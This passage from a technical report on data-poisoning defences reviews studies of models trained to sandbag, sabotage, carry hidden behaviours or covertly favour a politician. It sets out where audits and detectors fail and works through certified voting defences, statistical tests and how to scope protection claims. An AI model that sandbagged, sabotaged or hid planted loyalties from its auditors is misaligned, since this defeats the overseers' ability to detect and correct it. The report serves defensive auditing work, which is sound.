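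Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct example of a task restored full performance on that task in both altered models. The same training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Defenders did much better in a successor study, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), which compared three models trained to sabotage work at Anthropic with two benign ones. All five did about equally well on capability benchmarks. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor who reviewed the results correctly identified all five models within two hours.

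The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. Someone checking for a planted mechanism should therefore read the most extreme results as well as the averages. The game was fairly easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

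In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on many more models. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and ran an AI investigator 16 times per model with each set of tools. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the training method that was easiest to audit and 22.2% for the hardest. On models trained with the hardest method, most of the tools made the investigator do worse.

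A defence that works against poison installed one way may fail against poison installed another way, even when the resulting behaviour is the same. All 56 models in the benchmark were altered, so it can't measure how often a defence wrongly flags a clean model. These games planted behaviours or objectives, and none tested whether defenders could find a chosen internal structure planted through correctly labelled data.

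### Ruling out chance

Even a perfect test for the wrong rule can't show that someone planted that rule. Suppose again that 70% of classifiers trained on trusted invoices learn the order-number rule (B), and the other 30% learn the register rule (A). A suspect classifier with rule B could therefore have learned it without any poisoning.

The company can learn more by training several classifiers on the suspect invoices with different random seeds. If all nine learn rule B, the probability of getting this by luck from clean data is

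0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04

With eight classifiers it would be 5.8%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The number of runs needed depends on how often clean data produces the rule.

| Share of clean runs that learn rule B | Suspect runs needed, all learning rule B | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5 | 3.1% |
| 70% | 9 | 4.0% |
| 90% | 29 | 4.7% |

An attack is therefore hardest to prove when it pushes models towards a rule they usually learn anyway. The bracket experiments suggested that this kind of attack may also be the easiest to carry out.

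The 4% figure is the chance of getting nine out of nine if the data is clean, not the chance that the data is clean. If the company put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 beforehand, and a successful attack always produces rule B, nine out of nine would raise that chance to only about 20%. A legitimate change in the invoices could have the same effect as poison.

The calculation also assumes that the company knows the 70% figure exactly. If it comes from 14 of 20 reference classifiers, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, and at 88% nine in a row would happen 32% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two groups directly, gives a probability of about 8%, or about 5% if the figure comes from 70 of 100 reference classifiers.

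A mixed result also doesn't show that the data is clean. Even if the poison raised the share of classifiers that learn rule B from 70% to 90%, all nine classifiers trained on the suspect data would learn it only 39% of the time.

### What small proxy runs can miss

A developer who trains a large language model only once has to make this comparison with smaller proxy models. The developer can train enough of these for the comparison, but the result may not apply to the large model.

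The amount of poison is hard to scale down. Suppose the full dataset contains 250 poisoned documents and each proxy trains on a random 1% of the data. A proxy would see two or three poisoned documents, so an attack that depends on their number would fail in the proxy but could still succeed in the full model. If the developer puts all the suspect documents into the proxy's dataset, their share is 100 times too high, and the proxy may learn something that the full model wouldn't. A careful developer would run both versions, since either the number or the share might matter.

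A clean result in a small proxy may also be too reassuring, because larger models can be more vulnerable to poisoning. *AI Integrity* cites a study of 24 models in which larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poison. Hu and colleagues' naturally triggered backdoor was also much stronger in larger models after post-training. The larger model might also choose between the two rules differently on clean data, which would make the 70% figure wrong for it.

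The detector may not transfer, as the TrojAI programme found with weight analysis. A developer can check for this by planting a known attack in proxy models of several sizes and measuring whether detection gets worse as the models grow. If it does, the developer has good reason to distrust the method at full size. A result showing no decline is encouraging, but it doesn't cover a mechanism that appears only in the largest model.

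The proxies should also go through the same post-training as the full model, because some planted behaviour becomes visible only then.

### Guarantees from voting

A certified defence avoids some of this uncertainty by proving that no attack below a given size can change a particular answer. The standard example is Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed for classifiers. It works as follows:

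1. Use a fixed rule to assign each training example to one of k groups. The rule can depend only on the example itself, so adding one example never moves another.
2. Train a separate classifier on each group, with a fixed random seed and the examples in a fixed order.
3. Let the k classifiers vote on each new input.

Adding or removing one training example changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the answer is safe against

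⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

additions or removals. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The division by 2 is there because a switched vote takes one from the winner and gives one to its rival.

If the vote is 60 to 40, nine poisoned documents can at worst make it 51 to 49, and a tenth could produce a tie. Editing an existing document counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the same margin protects against only four edits.

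*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison. The defender doesn't need to recognise the poison or know what the attacker wants for the guarantee to hold.

The drawback is that each classifier is trained on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The last column shows how many additions or removals the ensemble could withstand while classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

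| Dataset | Classifiers | Accuracy without an attack | Guaranteed number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

A few dozen examples are enough to train a classifier on digits but not on photographs. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, adding classifiers weakened the guarantee because the individual classifiers became so inaccurate.

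*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the earlier method's guarantee by using each example in several classifiers. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learner.

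The certificate guarantees that a limited amount of poison can't change one answer, but not that the answer is right or that the classifiers used a sound mechanism to reach it. If the company's genuine invoices lead all 100 classifiers to learn the order-number rule, they will all vote to approve a false invoice, and the method will certify that decision against at least 49 changes. Poison could also plant a mechanism in nine of the classifiers without changing the certified answer, and those nine votes might decide another case with a narrower margin.

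Voting could still help the invoice company if it assigned invoices to classifiers by supplier. All 300 of the fraudster's invoices would then go to one classifier and affect one vote, as long as the fraudster couldn't send invoices under other suppliers' names. If the company assigned each invoice separately, protecting a decision against 300 added invoices would take at least 600 classifiers, with at most 67 invoices each.

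The method is impractical for pretraining. Protecting against 250 added documents would require at least 500 separate models. If they shared the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their 13-billion-parameter model, each would get about 520 million, enough for a model of only 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training them would take less computing power than training the large model, but 500 very weak models can't replace one capable model by voting. Language models also produce long, varied texts, which rarely match closely enough to count as votes for the same answer.

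### What a claim of protection should state

No general guarantee is available, so a developer who says that a model is protected should state exactly what the evidence covers. The table uses invented test results to show how the invoice company might do this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | One registered supplier, who can add genuine invoices but can't change labels or other suppliers' invoices |
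| Budget | Up to 300 of 40,000 invoices (0.75%) |
| Structures covered | The order-number rule and the layout rule |
| Defenders' access | The classifier and all its training data, but no list of possible wrong rules |
| Detection rate | 27 of 30 classifiers with a planted rule (90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 97%) |
| False alarms | 1 of 30 clean classifiers that had learned the register rule (3%, with an interval of 0.6% to 17%) |
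| Cost | Two people for one day per classifier |
| Untested cases | Several suppliers working together, attackers who know the defence, and other wrong rules |

The intervals matter because 30 classifiers are a small sample, and the company can't rule out missing a quarter of successful attacks. It should also report how often clean data produces each wrong rule, or readers might take every detected rule as evidence of an attack.

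Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, show why a claim that a defence works should state what the defenders knew. They trained models of three sizes to covertly favour one politician, then tested audits that relied only on the models' responses. Five standard techniques found nothing when the auditors didn't know which politician to ask about. Even when they did know, no technique had a detection rate above 17% on any model. Testing a defence with auditors who already know what to look for can therefore make it look better than it would be in practice.

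They ran the same audits on the original, untrained models. An automated auditor with full knowledge of the loyalty saw the behaviour in 40% of its audits of the smallest trained model, but it saw similar behaviour in 70% of its audits of the same model before training. Without that comparison, the 40% would have looked like a successful detection.

A claim is also no longer supported once the developer changes something it depends on. If the invoice company adds a new source of invoices or retrains with a different kind of network, it should repeat the test. Ideally, someone outside the company should design the attacks. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations use a dedicated red team or a certification body, and *AI Integrity* proposes government-led exercises in which private security firms try to poison frontier models.

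A language-model developer could fill in most of the table for a simple backdoor. For mechanism-targeted poisoning, the developer could report results from proxy models, including their sizes and the structures tested, but would have to list the full-sized model under untested cases.
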